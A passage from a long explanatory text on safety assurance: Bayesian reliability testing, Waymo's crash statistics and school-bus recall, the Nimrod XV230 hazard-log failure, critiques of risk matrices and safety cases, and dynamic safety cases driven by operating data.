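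Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. In their baseline example, a safety system may fail on at most one demand in 10,000 (the required bound, *b*). The developers aimed for one in 100,000 (the engineering goal, ε). From evidence gathered before the tests, the assessor is 75% confident that they achieved this goal (θ = 0.75). The assessor specifies nothing else, so infinitely many priors fit these beliefs.

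The method then looks for the prior that gives the least confidence after *n* clean tests. The assessor's 75% has to go somewhere at or below the goal. The most pessimistic place is exactly at the goal, because a system that only just meets it is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean record. The other 25% goes just above the required bound. A system there is unacceptable by the smallest possible margin, so it has the best chance of passing tests that it ought to fail. Bayes' rule turns these two points into a formula:

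confidence = θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

Any other prior that fits the stated beliefs gives at least this much confidence. With the example's figures for *b* and ε, the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on how confident the assessor is at the start.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 20,500 |
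| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The first assessor needs a third fewer tests than the 29,956 from the simple formula, and the last needs almost twice as many. Good evidence from design and analysis can therefore replace much of the testing. But an assessor who exaggerates θ also needs fewer tests, much like the owner who gave the old runs full weight after retraining.

For driverless cars, Salako and Zhao set the required bound at one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, and the engineering goal at a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 75% confident that the car meets the goal needs about 186 million miles without a fatal event to be 95% confident that it meets the required bound.

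One fatal event raises the required test mileage to about 1.8 billion miles. The worst-case prior changes because an extremely safe car is now the least consistent with the evidence. The assessor must therefore set a limit on how safe a car could possibly be. Salako and Zhao use one fatal event in 10^15 miles, but a limit of one in 10^12 lowers the requirement to 1.1 billion miles. Nobody has evidence to choose between these limits, so after a failure the method is still conservative, but its exact output means little.

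### When one test resembles the next

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent, but the outcomes of real trials are often correlated. A car that drives into fog may make several mistakes in a row, and a simulator that repeats easy traffic may produce thousands of failure-free miles that provide little more evidence than one test.

Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The trials are independent if this probability equals the ordinary failure rate, and failures cluster if it is higher. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the method again finds the worst prior that fits what the assessor has stated.

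Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can make the bound on the failure rate much weaker. In one calculation, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the same tests justify 99% confidence only that the rate is below about 10%.

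Beyond a certain point, more clean tests reduce confidence. In the baseline example, if the assessor gives clustering a 1% probability, confidence that the system meets the required bound peaks at about 97.5% after some 55,000 clean tests, then falls to 79% after 300,000 and 34% after 500,000. This happens because a system that only just meets its goal should fail about five times in 500,000 tests. A perfectly clean record therefore starts to look like the result of a faulty test rather than a good system. The cases may be too easy, or the checker may miss failures.

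This decline depends on the method's pessimistic assumption that the system is no better than its goal. If the assessor allows that the system might have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. The absence of faults is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but hardly for a learned driver. When a test record is suspiciously clean, the practical advice is to check the test, for example by planting known faults to see whether the checker finds them. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the test is able to report a failure.

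Correlation between failures matters particularly for a fleet, because cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas human drivers make different ones.

### Planning a test around two errors

One way to get an answer in reasonable time is to count something more common than deaths. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every disengagement, which is when the technology fails and the safety driver has to take over. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses two years of these reports, from December 2017 to November 2019, mainly from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company.

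They assume that disengagements arrive at a constant average rate *m* per car per day, with each car driving 210 miles a day. The number of disengagements *y* in a test of τ car-days then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events:

P(*y*) = (*m*τ)^*y* × e^(−*m*τ) / *y*!

A test plan consists of a length τ and a maximum number of disengagements *c*. The fleet passes if it has no more than *c* disengagements. The California reports provide the prior for *m*.

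The fleet is unacceptable if *m* is 0.016 or more (about one disengagement every 13,000 miles) and good if *m* is 0.013 or less (about one every 16,000). The consumer's risk is the probability that a fleet that passed is unacceptable, and the producer's risk is the probability that a fleet that failed is good. Zheng and colleagues hold the consumer's risk at about 8.6% and examine how much a longer test lowers the producer's risk.

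| Disengagements allowed | Car-days | Miles | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 687 | 144,000 | 18.2% | 64% |
| 15 | 965 | 203,000 | 13.8% | 71% |
| 21 | 1,302 | 273,000 | 9.9% | 76% |
| 50 | 2,833 | 595,000 | Under 2% | Over 90% |

For a test of fixed length, allowing more disengagements lowers the producer's risk but raises the consumer's, and allowing fewer does the reverse. Only a longer test reduces both risks. Plans that allow no failures are popular because they are short, but they reject many good systems. The gate on the headquarters agent's upper bound has the same weakness. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would have less than a one-in-four chance of getting through 298 days without a failure.

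Zheng and colleagues also plan tests for a fleet that improves during the trial, using a growth curve fitted to the failure rate. For these tests they accept a higher consumer's risk of 13%, because a changing failure rate is harder to estimate.

These plans need only a few hundred thousand miles because disengagements are about 7,000 times as common as deaths. However, nobody knows how well disengagements predict crashes. A car that hands over cautiously may have many disengagements and few crashes, and a car that fails to notice its own mistakes may have the opposite. The prior is another weakness because it relies on cars from 2017 to 2019. If the company has since rewritten its software, the prior would need to be given less weight, like the headquarters agent's old runs.

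### Choosing the next test

A register usually contains more risks than anyone has time to test. Resolving uncertainty about a risk matters only if it could change what somebody does, so the most uncertain entry is not always the best one to test first. The value of information measures this benefit as the expected loss from the best decision made now, minus the expected loss from the best decision made after learning the answer.

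An invented agent has two risks, and its owner can avoid each by withholding one function. Withholding a function loses the owner 2 units of value and a failure loses 100, so using the function is worthwhile if the failure rate is below 2%. For risk A, the failure rate is 0.1% with probability 0.8 or 5% with probability 0.2.

| Choice for risk A | Cost if the rate is 0.1% | Cost if the rate is 5% | Expected cost |
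|---|---|---|---|
| Use the function | 0.1 | 5 | 1.08 |
| Withhold it | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Find out first, then choose | 0.1 | 2 | 0.48 |

Without more evidence, the owner should use the function, at an expected cost of 1.08. An owner who knew the true rate would use the function in the good case and withhold it in the bad one, at an expected cost of 0.48. Perfect knowledge of the rate is therefore worth 0.60, and no test of risk A can be worth more.

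Under risk B, the failure rate is either 0.1% or 1%, so using the function costs either 0.1 or 1. Both are less than 2, so the owner uses it at either rate. Learning the true rate is therefore worth nothing, even though the rate is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Real tests give imperfect knowledge, but the calculation works the same way. Ten trials of risk A are worth 0.23, fifty are worth 0.48 and a hundred are worth 0.57. If each trial costs 0.002, the first fifty cost 0.10, well below their value of 0.48. The second fifty would also cost 0.10 but add only 0.09, so the tester should stop after fifty and move to another risk.

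The method's weak point is the list of possible failure rates. Testing risk B has no value only because the owner has ruled out any rate above 2%. If there were even a small chance that B's rate was 20%, testing it could be well worth the money, and people are bad at imagining such possibilities in advance. The costs are also a judgement, and the company that pays for withholding a function is often not the one that suffers the failure. As with the weight on old runs, somebody other than the owner should probably set the possible rates and the costs in advance.

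Examples of choosing tests one at a time are easier to find in electronics than in driving. In *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification via Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026) simulate stress tests on computer chips, where the industry normally fixes the whole plan in advance. After each measurement, their program updates its estimate of how the chip is ageing, then picks the next voltage, current, temperature and duration. The share of tests that yielded a usable measurement without destroying the chip rose from 20% in the first 500 planning rounds to 54% in the last 500. Driverless cars are harder to test this way because nobody has a comparably good physical model of how they fail.

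### What Waymo's miles establish

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company was already driving more than 4 million miles a week at an earlier update, so it must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million soon after June. The figures below compare its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of city streets. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

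| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The result for serious crashes is strong. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 0.029 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. The comparison with humans would have to be wrong by a factor of seven to erase the difference. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the crash reports are public, the method has been peer reviewed, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. Some doubt remains about individual cases because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot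 get a report in time.

The miles driven so far do not show whether the cars kill fewer people. Waymo says it has driven too little to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and with one death it rises to 435 million miles. The figure is also based on the national death rate, which includes rural roads and freeways where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have raised a similar limitation, because the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

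Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the human behaviors that cause fatal crashes, such as speeding, but it cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

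The 271.3 million miles also mix many versions of the software. Waymo reasonably argues on statistical grounds that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and earlier studies of car safety pooled their data too. But anyone about to release a new version needs to know how safe that version is. At 4 million miles a week, a version that stays on the road for eight weeks covers 32 million miles. If it has no serious crash in that time, the upper bound on its serious crash rate is about 0.09 per million miles, which is still below the rate for human drivers. If it has no fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is nearly nine times the human death rate, and another version replaces it before more miles can lower that bound.

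Waymo therefore decides whether a release is safe enough by testing each candidate against acceptance criteria and setting out the argument in a safety case. It uses the crash data only later, to check whether that process works.

### The school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, one of those releases introduced a hazard that the crash figures could not show. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. Waymo's cars stopped, but sometimes drove on while children could still be crossing.

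Waymo explained the cause to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous alone, and test results for the feature from before August would not have shown how it would behave afterwards.

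| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to deploy a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
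| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

The complete fix came eight weeks after the first known case, which is quick for a car recall. Monitoring helped catch the problem, but so did media reports, which prompted the regulator's investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Police issued 12 citations for this single fault between 25 September and 14 November. Nobody was hit, so a register based on crashes per mile would have missed the problem, while one that tracked illegal passes per school bus encountered would have shown a change within days or weeks. This rate is a safety performance indicator, a quantity measured in operation that shows whether a claim in a safety case still holds.

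The hazard remained after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, most of them with human drivers.

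The November update had removed one cause of illegal passes, but this incident had a different cause. Closing the register entry when the update was complete would have meant treating the hazard as solved. It is safer to close causes one by one and keep the hazard open until the rate of illegal passes has stayed low for some time.

In November 2026, a year after the fix, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. That share depends on how long each period was, as well as on whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and if the count runs to autumn 2026, about nine months of school followed.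 A fix that cut monthly violations by three quarters would still leave more than half of the total in the later period, even if the fleet had not grown. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is not public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Without the numbers of violations and buses encountered, outsiders cannot work out whether the rate fell, or by how much.

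Waymo could also have limited where the cars drove while the evidence came in. In December 2025, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) described a request from Texas that the company stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient. In value-of-information terms, it kept driving around schools at those times while the failure rate was still uncertain. That could be right if stopping was expensive and the chance of hitting a child was tiny, but Waymo would be avoiding an expense to itself by exposing children to the risk.

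In two later recalls, Waymo limited when or where its cars could drive. In one, the cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, before it had a permanent remedy. In the other, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while engineers worked on the software.

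In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, days after California barred its cars from the state's freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. Its impressive record on city streets is therefore very weak evidence about freeway driving, and a register would need a separate entry for freeways, starting with a high upper bound on the risk.

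## The Nimrod aircraft: a hazard log that did not prevent an accident

A separate entry for freeways helps only if somebody assesses the risk properly and acts on the result. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) dating from the 1960s, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case, completed the year before, listed this fire hazard as H73, and the team responsible for the fleet had rated it "Tolerable".

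The judge Charles Haddon-Cave proposed risk cases in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report on this accident. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling in the air, run back along the fuselage, entered a compartment that should have stayed dry, and touched a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Some doubt remains because most of the wreckage disappeared. The RAF's own Board of Inquiry had considered a leaking pipe coupling an equally likely source. BAE Systems, whose predecessors designed the aircraft, responded that nobody would ever know the cause for certain, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

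Haddon-Cave traces the danger to three design decisions. The original manufacturer fitted the hot duct in about 1969. Its successor added an air-conditioning system fed by the duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. As with Waymo's school-bus fault, the danger came from the combination.

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, describes the case. According to Haddon-Cave's account of the fire, the RAF had maintained XV230 correctly, the crew had flown it correctly, and both the duct and the valve that released the fuel had worked as designed. A pass/fail test against the design would therefore have passed the aircraft on the day it exploded.

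### Who wrote the safety case and who signed it

Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, the company that later evaluated the ARCD agents, was the independent adviser.

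BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some, including H73, in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of them. The project team then classified the outstanding hazards itself, including H73, which it classified as "Tolerable".

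Nobody noticed because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", and treated the safety case as paperwork. Those 30 years were weak evidence that a rare fire would not happen. If the fleet flew about as much each year, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 86% (30/35) chance that 30 years without such a fire would be followed by another five without one. That leaves a one-in-seven chance of a fire. Counting only the 15 years between the 1989 modification and the handover raises that chance to one in four.

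The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims that were false when BAE and the project team made them.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
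| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

If the last claim was a rate for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have a leak every fortnight, which would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. The RAF already had the data to refute the claim, but nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. The safety case also missed the overflow from the valve, although crews had seen fuel escape from it during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back.

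The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods could have corrected much of this. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave says the staff at their base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

The project team also had other priorities. Between 2000 and 2006, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%, while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for Nimrods. A team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness had warned in 1998 about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain the team leader's failures but don't excuse them.

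### How a risk matrix works and where it misleads

The project team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". Army Technology reports that he thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

One word has this much influence because assessors rate hazards with a risk matrix. They choose one word for a hazard's likelihood and another for its severity, then read the rating from the cell where the two meet. This small matrix is an invented example.

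| Likelihood | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Medium |

An explosion that kills everyone on board is always catastrophic, so its risk rating depends entirely on the likelihood assigned to it. The matrix doesn't show whether "improbable" is based on somebody's impression or on three million flying hours without a leak, which is roughly the evidence needed to claim a rate of one leak per million hours.

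*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of such tables. One problem is that a single cell covers a wide range of risks. Suppose a cell holds every risk with a likelihood between 1% and 10% and a loss between £1 million and £10 million. A 1.1% chance of losing £1.1 million has an expected loss of £12,100. A 9.9% chance of losing £9.9 million has an expected loss of £980,100, which is 81 times as much, but both risks get the same rating. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

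A matrix can also rank two risks the wrong way round. Suppose each scale has only two grades, and a likelihood above 50% or a loss above £50 million counts as high. A 65% chance of losing £10 million is high only for likelihood, so it rates "Medium", with an expected loss of £6.5 million. A 45% chance of losing £30 million is low on both scales, so it rates "Low", although its expected loss is £13.5 million. Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as is common in safety. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of such a reversal involving two fuel leaks and a US military standard.

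Cox also proves a theorem that bears directly on H73, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains it in plain terms. Even if we require only that every risk rated "High" be larger than every risk rated "Low", a matrix can't rate any hazard in its lowest likelihood band "High", however many people the hazard could kill. That band includes likelihoods down to zero, so even a catastrophe can be unlikely enough to have a smaller expected loss than some risk rated "Low". If assessors put a hazard in that band by mistake, even the highest severity score can't raise its rating to "High".

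Researchers later checked Cox's warning against real data on infections from blood transfusions and found that the reversals did occur, but their practical scope was limited. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts many of the objections but finds matrices useful in workshops, where they prompt discussion and keep it on track. In a later article, Talbot complains that critics study badly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them.

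This is a fair defence of a matrix as an aid to discussion, but it doesn't apply well to the Nimrod, where people used the rating to decide whether to do further work and hardly discussed it. A better scale would not have saved XV230 either, because the leak rate behind the rating was wrong. A mechanic who saw a numerical estimate alongside its evidence could have refuted it more easily than the rating.

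### Whether safety cases invite confirming evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage it because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they should require. Leveson had advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson recalls that this led to a paper against adopting safety cases in the United States.

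Haddon-Cave made the same complaint, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the two sets of criticisms match closely. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Leveson would instead have the regulator prescribe the analysis. In the same thread, she argues that a company following a required process does not choose which information to supply, so the bias can't affect what it supplies. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in American civil aviation, where the regulator prescribes much of the process, don't suffer badly from the bias too. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under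 both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treated it.

These replies rest on professional experience, and nobody in the exchange had measured how often either system misses a hazard. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think some criticisms of safety cases are mistaken, but they find the charge of confirmation bias credible. They treat the effectiveness of safety cases as an open question.

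The Nimrod case supports part of Leveson's charge. BAE's analysts left H73 open rather than finding evidence that it was safe. The bias caused harm when people who believed the aircraft was safe classed the unfinished entry as tolerable. A prescribed process would have made it harder to leave the analysis unfinished, but the rating of "improbable" would still have depended on someone's judgment.

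### The illusion of control

In *MIS and Illusions of Control*, Helga Drummond (2011) argues more broadly that managers can mistake a representation for the thing it represents. This objection applies to the register itself, which summarises only a selection of risks. Managers who see each risk listed with an owner and an action may come to feel that they have more control over the project than they do.

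*The Politics of Risk* (Drummond, 1996) is a case study of Taurus, an £80 million computer project that failed. Drummond concludes that the balance of power between decision makers ultimately determines which risks an organisation accepts, and that formal risk analysis can make matters worse by encouraging people to press on. If so, the RAF might have accepted the risk even if the entry for H73 had been correct, because it needed the aircraft and the replacement was late.

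The 2011 article drew several replies. Liu (2011), in *Mirage Or Implementation Pitfalls*, defends registers as an effective tool. In the same issue of the Journal of Information Technology (2011), Alexander Budzier argues that managing risk means managing what people discuss, and that tools matter less.

The Nimrod case offers some support to both sides. Many people took a finished document as proof of a safe aircraft, as Drummond would predict. But BAE's reports also showed that 40% of the hazards were open. That should have ended any reader's illusion of control, but the illusion persisted because the people who signed the reports had not read them.

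A contributor to the *NYTimes* thread describes a hazard log that worked on a three-year railway project with 50 staff. At the end of the project, the contributor checked that evidence existed for every corrective action in the log. The contributor still agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias. One success reported by the person who did the checking is weak evidence, but it shows that the check the Nimrod lacked is feasible on a project of that size.

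### Haddon-Cave's reforms and the practitioners' answer

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable and wants to keep them. Besides the new name, he recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He said the cases should be succinct, accessible, proportionate to the risk and easy to understand. He also wanted a more modest definition, under which a risk case is "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

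Involving crews and mechanics would probably have helped most, since they knew how often couplings leaked and when the duct was hot. Brevity makes a register easier to read, and Haddon-Cave rightly complains of documents that give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. But people who shorten an entry may remove the evidence a reader would need to challenge it.

Safety-case specialists had already raised some of these points. In 2008, Tim Kelly of the University of York published a list of seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority reproduces in its manual. In one, the author claims that all hazards are acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, although the log may not fully support the claim. In another, an organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, wanted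 people writing safety cases to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than claim that the system is safe, and to identify where work remained.

The specialists answered, in effect, that people had misused a sound method. This is plausible, but a method that busy organisations regularly misuse still has a problem. After the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority found in its audits that people still understood safety cases poorly, and that many safety cases contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. The lessons have spread beyond aviation to the British nuclear regulator (ONR), whose guide for its inspectors, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the Nimrod.

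### What more frequent updating would have cured

The defence ministry defines a hazard log in ASEMS as a "continually updated record". The Nimrod's log fell well short of that, but updating it more often would have fixed only some of its faults.

| Fault | Would more frequent updating help? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A leak rate far below the real one | Yes | Somebody to count the leaks |
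| Ageing insulation on the duct | Yes | Regular inspection |
| No change to H73's rating after a duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004 | Yes | A rule that such an incident reopens the entry |
| Fire protection that did not exist | Hardly | A person who looks inside the compartment |
| Sign-off with 40% of hazards open | No | A rule that blocks sign-off |
| A "Tolerable" rating that nobody challenged | No | A reviewer who reads the evidence and can refuse it |
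| An owner under pressure to save money and keep aircraft flying | No | Somebody else with the power to restrict flying |

Dynamic safety cases, which link the argument to operating data, are aimed mainly at the faults in the first three rows.

If the rule for the fifth row forbade sign-off while any catastrophic hazard was open, the project team could have satisfied it by giving H73 a rating, as it did. A rule based on an entry's status encourages people to change the status. A limit on the upper bound would be harder to satisfy, because lowering the bound requires evidence, but an assessor could still have entered one leak per million flying hours as though it were data. Somebody outside the team has to check where the numbers come from, and QinetiQ's role shows that appointing an independent adviser does not ensure this. AI companies that assess the risks of their own models also need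 an outside reviewer who reads the evidence.

A reviewer who finds a bad rating also needs the power to restrict operations. An owner without that power can keep updating an entry while the aircraft continues to fly. Restrictions can stop short of grounding the whole fleet. A ban on air-to-air refuelling would have shortened patrols, but it would have removed the most likely source of the fuel while engineers worked on the duct.

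## Dynamic safety cases: arguments updated from operating data

The RAF had records of how often the Nimrod's fuel couplings leaked, but nobody compared the records with the safety case. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link claims in the argument to operating data, which raise or lower confidence in those claims while the system is running.

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. They wanted engineers to notice a failing claim before it led to an accident, so they argued that engineers should keep recalculating their confidence that a running system is safe and revise the argument behind it. They also recommended writing the argument formally enough for software to trace which claims depend on which data. The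 software can then make routine changes and pass the rest to people.

The work cycles through four stages: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. For the hospital's agent, the team would identify a doubt, such as whether the simulated alerts resemble real ones. It would monitor relevant data, such as how often staff reconnect a machine that the agent has cut off. It would then analyse whether the count is consistent with the claimed failure rate, and respond by changing the agent, its permissions or the argument.

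Traditional practice discourages changing a safety argument after approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a traditional view in which engineers establish enough confidence at the design stage to approve the system, and having to change the argument later means that it was invalid from the start. Denney had already argued against this view in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), saying that a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities". Both views are partly right. Revising a failure rate that the argument always treated as an estimate is ordinary maintenance, but if an unlisted hazard turns up, the argument was already wrong at approval.

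### How an indicator attaches to a claim

A safety performance indicator usually links the data to the argument, like the rate of illegal passes per school bus in Waymo's case. Aviation has long used such indicators, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, brought them to driverless cars. An indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure, and engineers attach it to a particular claim. For the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses, the indicator might be at most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. Under UL 4600, a breach of the threshold means the claim is false.

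Engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, such as how often a car's vision system identifies objects with low confidence. Leading indicators give earlier warning, but somebody has to show that they predict harm. The disengagements in the Californian reports needed the same evidence.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to choose a threshold, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The danger is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline and runs off the side. One safeguard disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted, for instance because the runway markings are hidden.

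This safeguard worked in 24 of the example's 32 flight tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation to that average, which gives 82.5%, and set the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

Ten operations are too few to show whether a safeguard has deteriorated. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would breach the indicator in 47% of such windows, and one that had deteriorated to 60% would pass in 17% of them. A longer window would separate the two cases better, but the alarm would come later. People who receive a false alarm every other week will probably learn to ignore the indicator, so the threshold needs to be set as carefully as the claim.

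### Passing new counts through a safety architecture

A breached indicator shows which claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the aircraft has become. Denney and Pai therefore connect the counts to the safety architecture, a model of how causes lead to accidents and which safeguards are meant to prevent them. They draw it as a bow tie, with the causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the consequences on the right. In the taxiing example, the causes are a faulty controller and hidden runway markings. Four safeguards are meant to keep these causes from producing the hazard, and emergency braking is meant to keep the hazard from leading to an accident.

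Suppose operators want to free the runway sooner, so they let the aircraft drift further before the neural network disengages. The safeguard then fails its original requirement in 4 of 10 operations. Denney and Pai insist on counting failures against the original requirement, because if operators also loosened the definition of failure, they would see no change in the failure rate.

The update uses Bayes' rule, as for the headquarters agent. Adding 6 successes and 4 failures changes Beta(24, 8) to Beta(30, 12), which lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. The estimated chance of hidden markings rises from 5% to 6.7%. Software then recalculates the chance of an accident from the new values. Later in the example, operators also delay the emergency braking.

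| Stage | Chance of leaving the runway, per 100,000 taxi operations | Compared with the approved baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 | 1 |
| Neural network disengages later | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Emergency braking also starts later | 24 | 15 times |

Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift. Each change makes the operation more efficient and no accident follows, so nobody notices the danger rising. The first change raises the risk by half but leaves the hazard in the same cell of the risk matrix, rated "Low". The second takes the risk above the approved limit, possibly before any aircraft has run off a runway. A register that recorded the ratio of current risk to baseline risk would show both increases.

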